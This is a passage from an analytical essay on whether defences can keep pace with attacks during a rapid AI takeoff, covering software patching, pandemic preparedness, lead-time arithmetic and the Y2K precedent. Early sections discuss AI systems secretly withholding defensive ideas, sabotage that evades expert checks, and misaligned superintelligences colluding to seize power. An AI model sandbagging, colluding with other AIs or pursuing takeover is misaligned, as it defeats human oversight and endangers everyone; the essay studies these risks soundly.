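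Kokotajlo said he would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier during the intelligence explosion. Since early 2024 the lead on Epoch's Capabilities Index has typically changed hands about every seven weeks, so competition among public models has been close enough. It may not stay that close if the leaders' unreleased models are now speeding up their research. Kokotajlo also said that at least one of the close rivals would need a trustworthy AI, and he expected the extra work of making one to set a company back by more than three months.

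### Would the AI work for the defenders?

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, thought Buterin's argument depended on there being many independent AIs. In *AI 2027*, the best AIs all belong to one coalition, and any new defensive technology would come from them. If a defence threatened their plans, they could produce a poor version or fail to invent it. Demski doubted that even thousands of AI companies would solve this, because they would all train their models with similar methods and data.

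Davidson thought people could catch an AI withholding its best ideas. OpenBrain could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences and separately ask human experts for 50. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had missed, that would be some evidence of sabotage, and the company could train the AI not to do it again. He conceded that OpenBrain probably wouldn't put in this much effort.

Kokotajlo answered that if outside experts listed the ten best ways for OpenAI to prevent a dangerous concentration of power, OpenAI might well be doing none of them. Few would treat that as proof of bad intentions, because people disagree about what a responsible company should do. Similarly, he argued, an AI could run many impressive defence projects and leave out the ones that would stop the AI itself.

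Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, pointed out that a company has far more power over its own AI than a few campaigners have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo agreed that things would be different if everyone at OpenBrain distrusted the AI, but he was imagining leaders who trusted it. Davidson's test could work, but only for a company suspicious enough to run it and believe a bad result. It also works only while human experts can still come up with ideas the AI should have found.

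Having several powerful AIs doesn't help if they cooperate against people. Finnveden thought that several misaligned superintelligences would probably join forces and divide the gains. Davidson asked why one of them wouldn't make a deal with people instead and report the others. People can offer contracts backed by courts, whereas AIs plotting to seize power are already breaking promises to somebody. Finnveden favoured trying such deals, but doubted that people would credibly offer enough, or could tell which AI was honest when two superhuman AIs accused each other.

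To defend against superhuman persuasion, Buterin wanted everyone to have an AI that runs on their own device and is explicitly loyal to them. A person facing a superhuman persuader would then have the help of an AI only slightly weaker than the persuader. His example was Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone. He admitted that getting everyone to use such tools within the scenario's timetable would be very difficult, but thought it might be enough to equip politicians, civil servants and some programmers.

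Kokotajlo replied that in the scenario nobody knows how to make an AI loyal to anyone until it is too late. The only other company with a comparably capable AI adviser is OpenBrain's Chinese rival, which has been racing just as hard, and American leaders wouldn't trust its AI anyway. Private assistants in 2026 are also at an early stage. Buterin's description of one, *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026*, opens by warning readers not to copy his tools and assume they are secure.

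Yudkowsky doubted that people would build defences early even when they could. He asked where he could find an AI that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis (delusions some people develop during long conversations with chatbots), and why nobody had built one before the problem appeared. He added that even Covid-19 had not ended research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone led to massive investment in defences.

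A longer takeoff would make it easier to resolve the dispute over the six-month lag and Yudkowsky's question. Both are about time, the latter because a defence that nobody starts will never be ready. The disputes over withheld defences, cooperating AIs and loyal advisers are about trust, so extra time would help only if people used it to learn how to check what an AI is really trying to do. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thought this ability might matter more than whether anyone could build a trustworthy human-level AI by 2028.

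### Software as a test of the optimistic view

Buterin made his strongest claim about software. In the short term, he wrote, an attacker with exclusive access to a superintelligent bug finder would find many flaws. But if everyone has such tools, he argued, developers can check their code before releasing it, and attackers have nothing left to find. He still expected some bugs to remain, because people can't state exactly what they want a program to do or because companies put new features ahead of security in unimportant software. He thought neither reason would apply to systems that keep people alive.

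His evidence in 2025 was thin. It included a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, from a survey he had an AI tool compile. He acknowledged that he was more optimistic than most security experts.

Firefox has since provided a better test. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026). Mythos Preview had found 271 of them, and 180 of those were serious enough that an attacker might be able to exploit them just by getting someone to visit a malicious page. The Decoder reports that some of the flaws were up to 20 years old, and that Mozilla will soon have AI check every code change automatically, much as Buterin had predicted.

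Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". It argues that flaws are finite and that attackers used to benefit from those that skilled people could find but automated tools could not. An attacker could spend months looking for one of these, while developers had to find them all. If AI makes every flaw easy to find, that advantage shrinks. Mozilla also reports seeing no flaws that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, so it doesn't expect future models to discover entirely new kinds.

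This also partly answers Yudkowsky, since Mozilla used the new AI for defence months before attackers could download anything similar. But Mozilla had unusual advantages. It owns the code, has a large security team and can send updates directly to users. More than 100 people wrote code for the fixes, according to Thurrott's *Mozilla Patched 423 Security Vulnerabilities in Firefox in April*, and others tested them and managed the releases. The volunteers facing Glasswing's backlog of unpatched flaws have no comparable resources.

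Defenders also need to remove flaws faster than programmers add them. A program with 1,000 flaws that loses 100 a month and gains 20 would have none left in just over a year. If programmers used AI to write much more code and added 100 flaws a month, the total would never fall. Mozilla warns of a version of this risk, that AI-written programs could become too complex for people to understand.

Formal verification would avoid some of this, and Kleppmann, in *Prediction* (2025), expects AI to make it part of mainstream software engineering. Buterin is also enthusiastic, but his *Vitalik: What is the key to the next phase of Ethereum?* (2026) gives examples of verified software that failed. One encryption library produced different keys on different machines from the same input, because its developers had not finished the proofs for one part of the code. He concludes that the technique works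 best when a program's goal is much simpler than the program. That is true of many encryption functions, but much less true of a whole web browser.

In the same article, he calls AI bug-finding a severe but transitional problem. The length of that transition matters a great deal in a fast takeoff. Checking code before release protects new software, but a factory controller installed in 2015 keeps its old flaws until someone updates or replaces it. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed with Mozilla's optimism, provided defenders can write patches and get them to users quickly.

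### What a tenfold speed-up leaves

Buterin's comparison between the strongest and second-strongest AI assumes that AI speeds up defence about as much as attack. AI can speed up a project only where it can do the work. If a project takes T months and AI makes a fraction f of the work s times faster, the new length is

T(1 − f + f/s)

A 36-month defence programme might need 12 months for design and analysis and 24 months for manufacturing, installation and training. If AI does the design and analysis ten times faster, those 12 months become 1.2 and the programme takes 25.2 months. Even if AI did that work instantly, the programme would still take 24 months. For the programme to finish within a year, AI would have to do about 27 of the original 36 months' work ten times faster.

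The table applies the same calculation to four kinds of defence. The patching times come from the earlier example, and the vaccine and the law are real cases. The 24-month refit and the thinking time in the last two rows are assumptions.

| Defence | Original length | Part done ten times faster | New length | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching a software flaw | 89 days | 14 days of writing the fix | 76 days | scheduled releases, installation |
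| Pfizer-BioNTech's Covid-19 vaccine | 326 days | 103 days before the first injection | 233 days | immune responses, infections among volunteers |
| Refitting ventilation in a city's schools | 24 months | 4 months of surveys and design | 20 months | parts, builders, access to classrooms |
| EU powers over general-purpose AI | 63 months | 12 months of drafting and analysis | 52 months | negotiations, votes, notice to companies |

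None of these becomes even twice as fast. The vaccine figure overstates how much AI would help, because the 103 days included making the first doses and other laboratory work.

The calculation treats the slow part as fixed, which may be too pessimistic. AI could help people find a plan with fewer slow steps, such as putting portable filters in classrooms instead of rebuilding the ventilation. Operation Warp Speed saved months by producing vaccines while trials were still running, and a government can hire more builders. If a better plan halved the 24 slow months in the first example, the programme would take 13.2 months, slightly longer than a one-year window. But many of these savings require someone to spend money or accept a risk before the need is certain, and AI can't make that decision for them.

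### Do attackers face the same slow steps?

In hacking, defenders mostly don't catch up by using the same AI. An attacker can search for a flaw, write the attack and run it entirely on computers. If AI makes 95% of that work ten times faster, the attack takes about a seventh as long as before, while the 36-month defence programme still takes 70% as long, or about 25 months.

Suppose an attacker needs 14 days to build a working attack by studying a newly released fix, and users install the fix after 45 days, leaving them exposed for 31 days. If AI builds the attack ten times faster, it is ready in 1.4 days and users are exposed for almost 44. A developer who also uses AI can release the fix sooner, but that doesn't shorten the exposure after release. Users would have to install the fix within about 32 days to be as safe as before. The security company zkSecurity also argues that most attackers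 adapt to AI more quickly than most defenders.

Attackers do have one lasting disadvantage. Schneier points out in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* that once defenders have installed a fix, attackers can never use that flaw against them again and have to keep finding new ones. This favours defenders over many years, but it helps less during a six-month window in which most of the fixes have yet to reach users.

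Biological attackers share more of defenders' delays. Someone making a pathogen has to obtain materials, learn laboratory techniques and wait for cells to grow. If planning takes 8 months of a 24-month project and AI does it ten times faster, the project still takes almost 17 months. Defenders can use that time if the warning comes early enough, and DNA suppliers might extend it by screening their orders.

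Once an attacker releases a pathogen, their work is finished. The pathogen spreads from person to person, but someone has to make, transport and administer every dose of vaccine. Defenders also have to test the vaccine for safety and get a regulator's approval, while the attacker has to do neither. AI therefore helps defenders catch up least when they have to reach millions of people.

Davidson's argument about the six-month lag is strongest for a takeover that needs drones, power plants and factories, because the attacker then faces delays similar to a defender's. It has to dig foundations, wait for machines and train or build a workforce, just as a government refitting its schools does. The parallel is much weaker for laws, since a legislature may need years to pass a rule on AI misuse, while a criminal can ignore the rule without any such delay.

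### When could robots shorten the physical work?

The slow steps might get faster. Buterin expects a robot economy to bring manufacturing techniques that can make many defensive devices locally, without global supply chains. He doesn't say when, and the timing matters at least as much as how good the robots are.

Suppose robots make the physical part of the 36-month programme three times faster. If they are available from the start, the programme takes 1.2 months of design and 8 months of physical work, or just over 9 months in total. If they arrive in month r, after people have begun the physical work without them, the programme ends in month

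r + (25.2 − r)/3

Robots that arrive after 18 months bring the finish forward from month 25.2 to month 20.4. They would have to arrive in the first five and a half months for the work to finish within a year. If the physical work doesn't begin until the robots arrive in month 18, it ends in month 26, later than it would without robots.

Building the robots also requires factories, chips and electricity, which have long lead times of their own. In *AI 2027*, robot-built factories spread widely in 2030. If Anthropic's assessment of GLM-5.3 is right, anyone could download Mythos-level hacking ability in September 2026, more than three years earlier. On the scenario's timetable, robots might arrive in time to help refit buildings against a pandemic in the 2030s, but people will have to replace the vulnerable hospital computers of 2026 themselves.

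Robots would also help attackers with physical work. A country whose robots let it fit filters three times faster can probably also build drones faster, and so can an AI that controls those robots. Buterin's first precondition would then matter more than the robots' speed, because the defences depend on who controls the robots.

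## Which defences must be built in advance, and which can wait?

Even with AI's help, a defence that needs factories, builders or votes may take longer than the window allows. People then have to start before the warning. If the defence has a lead time L and the window is W, they must start at least

L − W

before the warning comes. A two-year building programme facing a six-month window therefore has to start 18 months early. If L is shorter than W, people can wait for the warning. The table applies the rule to four of the lead times given earlier.

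| Defence | Lead time | Head start, three-year window | Head start, one-year window | Head start, six-month window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching a flaw through ordinary releases | 3 months | none | none | none |
| Refitting ventilation in a city's schools | 24 months | none | 12 months | 18 months |
| IFP's plan to find and patch open-source flaws | 36 months | none | 24 months | 30 months |
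| A law like the EU AI Act | 63 months | 27 months | 51 months | 57 months |

If AI speeds up surveys and design enough to cut the school refit to about 20 months, the head start needed for a six-month window falls from 18 months to 14. But a city can rely on the shorter head start only if that AI already exists when it does the surveys and design, which come first. If the AI arrives at the same time as the warning, a city that started 14 months earlier will have done that work at the old speed and will finish four months late. AI that arrives with the warning can shorten a project already under way only if it speeds up work near the end, such as analysing trial results.

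### The case for waiting

Later AI may do some of the work better and for almost nothing. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give the example of drug discovery in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. If AI will soon search for new drugs far faster than chemists can, a chemist who searches by hand today makes a difference only until that AI arrives.

*Which questions can't we punt*, an essay on how to prioritise research into AI strategy, turns this into a general policy. It predicts that the capacity for such research will grow 100-fold, perhaps in about five years, though it could take anywhere from 18 months to 15 years. If a question doesn't need an answer before then, work on it today could be worth orders of magnitude less. The essay therefore recommends postponing questions about later stages, such as how to divide up space, unless there is a particular reason to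 hurry. It still recommends a little work now on a first answer, in case some of these questions can't wait after all.

The philosopher Toby Ord replied that this depends on how sure one is that AI will later do the work. If there is a 50% chance that AI will do over 100 times as much work on a question, and a 50% chance that it will add nothing, today's work keeps about half its value. If the chance that AI does the work rises to 90%, today's work keeps about a tenth. One project can easily be more than twice as valuable as another, so a 50% chance of being made redundant is often not enough reason to drop the more valuable one.

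Ord doubted anyone could often be more than 90% sure. Outsiders might not have access to the best AI, people might need the answers sooner than expected, and AI might become good at engineering long before it becomes good at conceptual questions. One of the essay's authors thought higher confidence was reasonable for anything a very advanced AI would find easy.

That exchange was about research, which AI might speed up more than almost anything else. Another commenter pointed out that other kinds of preparation, such as disease monitoring and biological defences, have delays that thinking can't remove. It is therefore better to consider which steps of a defence can wait than whether the whole defence can. A health ministry can leave designing a vaccine until later, but if it also puts off building the factory, it will have nowhere to make the vaccine.

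Waiting also lets people learn more about the threat. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord used the term "nearsightedness" for the problem that the further away a risk is, the more likely early work is to be misdirected. The Ebola vaccine stockpile of 2026 is an example, since nobody had shown that it would work against the virus that appeared.

Stockpiles also expire. A $1 billion stockpile of masks with a five-year shelf life costs $200 million a year to maintain. If the attack comes in the fifteenth year, the government will have bought the masks three times.

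### The case for acting now

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the opposite case by imagining that every scientific, technological and political development from 1925 to 2025 happened in the ten years after 1925. The Manhattan Project would start in October 1926, and the first bomb would fall on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would take 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

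A tenfold speed-up in technology would shrink a two-year window to about ten weeks. The parts of L that depend on people would take as long as before, because people can't think ten times faster, and elections and committee meetings follow fixed schedules. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to technology advancing at its usual pace while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Their thought experiment assumes the tenfold speed-up, so it isn't evidence that one will happen.

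They then ask when people can safely leave a problem to superintelligent AI that does what they want. They describe three situations in which people can't:

- The problem arrives before the AI that could solve it. Someone might use AI of intermediate ability to seize control of a country, for example, and would then also control the more capable AI that came later.
- An opportunity to act closes first. Treaties take years to negotiate, and early agreements on subjects such as autonomous weapons set precedents that are hard to change.
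- Early work affects how soon AI can help, who is able to use it, or what kind of advice it gives.

The first situation could easily apply to engineered disease. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* suggests that early AI might raise the yearly risk of an engineered pandemic before superintelligent AI develops ways to prevent one.

Some opportunities close because people learn who has won. The United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything. They could agree today that whoever wins the race to superintelligence will share power and resources with the other. Once one of them has won, it has little reason to offer the other anything.

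Some preparations for the third situation require very few resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that British and American civil servants in sensitive areas can't easily use the most powerful AI models. If an agency settles the contracts and privacy rules in advance, it can start using a new model for defence at once, instead of negotiating them after the warning and adding that time to L.

Governments can also change their procedures in advance. In 2020, advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration met to consider the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest this may have been because the agency has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. Setting a shorter notice period for emergencies would take almost no resources, but someone has to notice the rule and change it before the emergency.

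Officials also have limited attention, which the L − W rule doesn't account for because it treats each threat separately. Suppose three warnings come on the same day, and each response needs the same officials for two months before anyone can start work. Officials would get to the third threat four months late, leaving two months of a six-month window. If the government had prepared for one of the threats in advance, they would get to the last one two months sooner.

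### When is it worth building early?

These arguments can be combined in a simple rule. Let p be the probability that the threat appears, H the harm that only early building would prevent, and C the extra cost of building early. Building early is worthwhile if

p × H > C

Suppose a defence takes 24 months to build and costs $10 billion today, and there is a 50% chance that the threat will ever appear. If the government waits for a warning, AI will have cut the price to $6 billion by the time one comes. The government will pay only if there is a warning, so waiting costs $3 billion on average. Building early therefore costs an extra $7 billion on average.

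H depends on the window. Suppose that once an attack becomes possible, there is a 1% chance each month that it happens, and that the defence would prevent $100 billion of harm. With a six-month window, a government that waits for the warning is unprotected for 18 months. The chance of an attack in that time is about 16.5%, so H is about $16.5 billion and p × H is about $8.3 billion. That is more than $7 billion, so the government should build early.

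With a one-year window, the unprotected period is 12 months and p × H is only $5.7 billion, so the defence should wait. With a three-year window, a defence begun at the warning is ready in time, so building it earlier prevents no additional harm.

Different assumptions about what AI can do may reverse the decision. If AI also shortened the project to 20.4 months, as in the school example, p × H for the six-month window would fall to $6.7 billion, and waiting would be slightly better. Waiting would also be better if AI cut the later price to $2 billion, because building early would then cost $9 billion more.

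The rule has problems when the harm is extreme. A large enough harm H can justify almost any expense, however small its probability p, and a government that spent money on every imaginable disaster would soon run out. The rule also treats a 1% chance of losing $100 billion the same as a certain loss of $1 billion. Most people who buy insurance would disagree, and a government should probably pay more than the rule allows to prevent an irreversible catastrophe.

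Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023) make a much more detailed version of this calculation for pandemics in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*. They put the chance of a pandemic at least as severe as Covid at about 1% a year. They estimate that pandemics of all sizes will cost the world an average of $712 billion a year, including lost lives, output and schooling.

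One study compares waiting for a pandemic with building enough vaccine capacity in advance to vaccinate 70% of the world's people within six months. The advance programme would cost $60 billion at first and $5 billion a year afterwards. It would more than halve the time needed to finish vaccinating people, and its net benefit would be over $500 billion more than that of waiting. At the study's discount rate of 4%, the programme's total cost is about $185 billion in present value, so it would still be better than waiting if it cost three times as much.

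Their estimate assumes that no pandemic will be deadlier than the highest credible estimates for the 1918 flu, and that epidemics will keep arriving as often as they did in the most recent 20 years of data. AI-assisted bioterrorism could make both assumptions too optimistic. Researchers dispute the value of p even for natural pandemics. In *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics*, Glennerster, Che and colleagues cite an estimate of three Covid-scale pandemics a century, about three times as many. Researchers disagree this much even with records of epidemics since 1600, and they have almost no record of attacks made possible by AI.

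### Finished defences, standby capacity and starting from scratch

A government can build *standby capacity* as a middle option between finishing a defence now and doing nothing until the warning. This means paying in advance for the slowest parts of a response and leaving the rest until people know what they are facing. Standby capacity could include factories, networks of trial sites, contracts that require suppliers to respond when called, and rules that regulators have already approved.

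Suppose standby capacity in the previous example costs an extra $3 billion and leaves nine months of work after the warning. The table adds each strategy's extra cost to the expected harm while people are still unprotected, in billions of dollars.

| Window | Finished defence | Standby capacity | From scratch | Best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | 7 | 3 | 0 | from scratch |
| One year | 7 | 3 | 5.7 | standby capacity |
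| Six months | 7 | 4.5 | 8.3 | standby capacity |
| Almost none | 7 | 7.3 | 10.7 | finished defence |

Standby capacity does well here because it removes 15 of the 24 months for less than half the extra cost of a finished defence. It's also a reasonable choice for a government that doesn't know how long the window will be, since it is close to the best option unless the window is long.

Standby capacity may be less effective in practice, because a missing part can delay everything else. In the 2026 Ebola outbreak, manufacturers had doses ready long before researchers could test whether they worked. A factory that is ready in a week doesn't make the vaccine available sooner if the trial still takes eight months.

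Companies have little reason to keep spare capacity at their own expense. Glennerster and colleagues later noted that Covid vaccines sold for less than $60 a course in 2022, while the estimated benefit to society was $6,200. Governments can pay for research and equipment directly or promise to buy a successful product. A promise works well when the buyer can describe the product, such as a vaccine against Lassa fever. It is harder to use for an unknown pathogen, so basic technology and flexible methods will probably need direct payment.

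Governments may also hope that another country will pay, because a country that builds its own capacity in advance competes less for doses during a pandemic, which helps everyone else. But Glennerster and colleagues find that the United States would gain $61 billion more by preparing alone than by waiting, so it doesn't need to wait for an international agreement.

Keeping the capacity may be harder than building it, and it protects people only if it still exists when they need it. A University of Chicago summary of *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* warned that valuable mRNA vaccine capacity was already at risk of being decommissioned after Covid.

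The same approach works outside medicine. A hospital could contract a firm to install urgent patches within three days, and decide in advance who may take a machine offline. A city could agree prices with air filter suppliers and test how quickly they deliver. Toner also suggests preparing plans for economic recovery after a major AI-driven cyberattack, which would cost far less than duplicating every vulnerable system.

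### A deadline everyone knew

The Year 2000 problem shows how people prepare when they know the date of the threat. Many programs stored years as two digits, so they might treat 2000 as 1900 and calculate that someone born in 1965 was −65 years old. An organisation that needed three years to find, repair and test its programs had to start by the beginning of 1997.

The US Social Security Administration began preparing its computers for the year 2000 in 1989, and by the end of 1998 the government had announced that they were ready. Others started much later. President Clinton created a council to coordinate preparations only in February 1998. The government told federal agencies to finish their most important systems by the end of March 1999, which left nine months to fix any that were late. About 92% of those systems met the deadline.

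Engineers could test their repairs by setting a computer's clock forward. They also got some early warnings, for instance when shops' card machines rejected credit cards that expired in 2000. Engineers with too little time to rewrite every date could use a shortcut called windowing, in which a program reads 00 to 29, say, as 2000 to 2029 and leaves the stored data unchanged.

The US Commerce Department estimated that the country spent about $100 billion on the Y2K bug, and the start of 2000 brought only scattered failures, though some were serious. In Sheffield, England, a hospital program miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them incorrect estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

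Critics argued that governments had spent too much, because countries such as Italy had done far less and also had few problems. The comparison is not entirely fair, since those countries used software that international suppliers had already repaired, and many relied less on computers. But the critics were probably right about minor systems. If a video shop's program would take a day to fix, its owner lost little by waiting to see whether it broke, so H in the expected-value rule was close to zero.

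### Why an unknown deadline is harder

AI has no known deadline like the Y2K bug's 1 January 2000. Ord's *Broad Timelines* argues that there isn't enough evidence to know when AI will start to transform the world, and that people should plan for that uncertainty.

Uncertainty about when a threat will appear makes delay riskier. Suppose a threat is equally likely to appear in any month of the next five years. A defence that takes 24 months to build has a 60% chance of being ready in time if work starts today, but only a 40% chance if work starts a year from now. If people knew the threat would appear at the end of the five years, they could wait up to three years to start without losing any protection.

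Not knowing when the threat will arrive also makes preparations harder to sustain politically. After two quiet years, officials can't tell whether the threat is late or was never coming, and a minister who needs money for something else will be tempted to assume the latter. Managers preparing for the Year 2000 bug could answer such a minister by pointing to a fixed deadline.

An agreed warning sign would help governments decide when to activate standby capacity. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that if each advance in AI is modest, people may never agree that anything serious is happening. They propose defining a trigger in advance, such as the point when AI has automated half the work of machine-learning researchers. Such a trigger would come too late for a two-year building programme if the dangerous capability appeared six months afterwards.

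Unlike the Y2K bug, AI threats may involve an attacker who searches for unrepaired computers. Repairing 92% of important systems prevents most accidental failures, but an attacker can concentrate on the other 8%. Defenders also can't check what a future model will do the way Y2K programmers could test a computer by setting its clock forward, although tests on the newest models give them some idea.

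### Sorting the main defences

Completing defences in advance makes most sense where people already know what to build and it will be useful against many threats, as with respirators and air filters. Replacing old hospital computers early also makes sense, because their weaknesses are already known and later AI could do little of the work more cheaply.

Vaccines and software patches depend on details that people may learn only at the last moment, so it makes sense to keep the capacity to make them on standby. Developers should still fix the flaws they already know about. The case for waiting is less clear for rewriting old programs in safer languages, since AI is making this much cheaper but users will need time to test the new versions. Starting with a few programs that hospitals and utilities depend on would give people practice without the expense of rewriting every program at today's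 prices.

| Defence | Main strategy | What to do before the warning | What can wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respirators for essential workers | finished | buy them, store them and replace expired filters | deciding where to send extra supplies |
| Cleaner indoor air | finished | install portable filters and begin the slowest refits | extra filters for the worst-affected places |
| Equipment that can't receive patches | finished | replace it or disconnect it from the internet | very little |
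| Disease surveillance | finished | staff laboratories and sequence samples routinely | a test for the particular pathogen |
| DNA synthesis screening | finished | require every supplier to screen orders and customers | adding newly discovered dangerous sequences |
| Vaccines | standby | prepare prototypes, factories, trial sites and approval rules | the final design and the doses |
| Software patching | standby | fix known flaws, hire staff and arrange rapid installation | fixes for flaws nobody has found |
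| Emergency laws | standby | pass reporting duties and powers with clear triggers | the decision to use the strongest powers |
| Testing AI safeguards | standby | give evaluators access and build the test systems | tests of models that don't exist yet |
| Rewriting old software | standby, with a few early projects | convert and test the most important programs | most other programs |
| Searching for new drugs | mostly from scratch | collect data and keep laboratories ready | much of the search itself |
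| Defences against distant technologies, such as nanotechnology | from scratch | train a few experts | nearly everything else |
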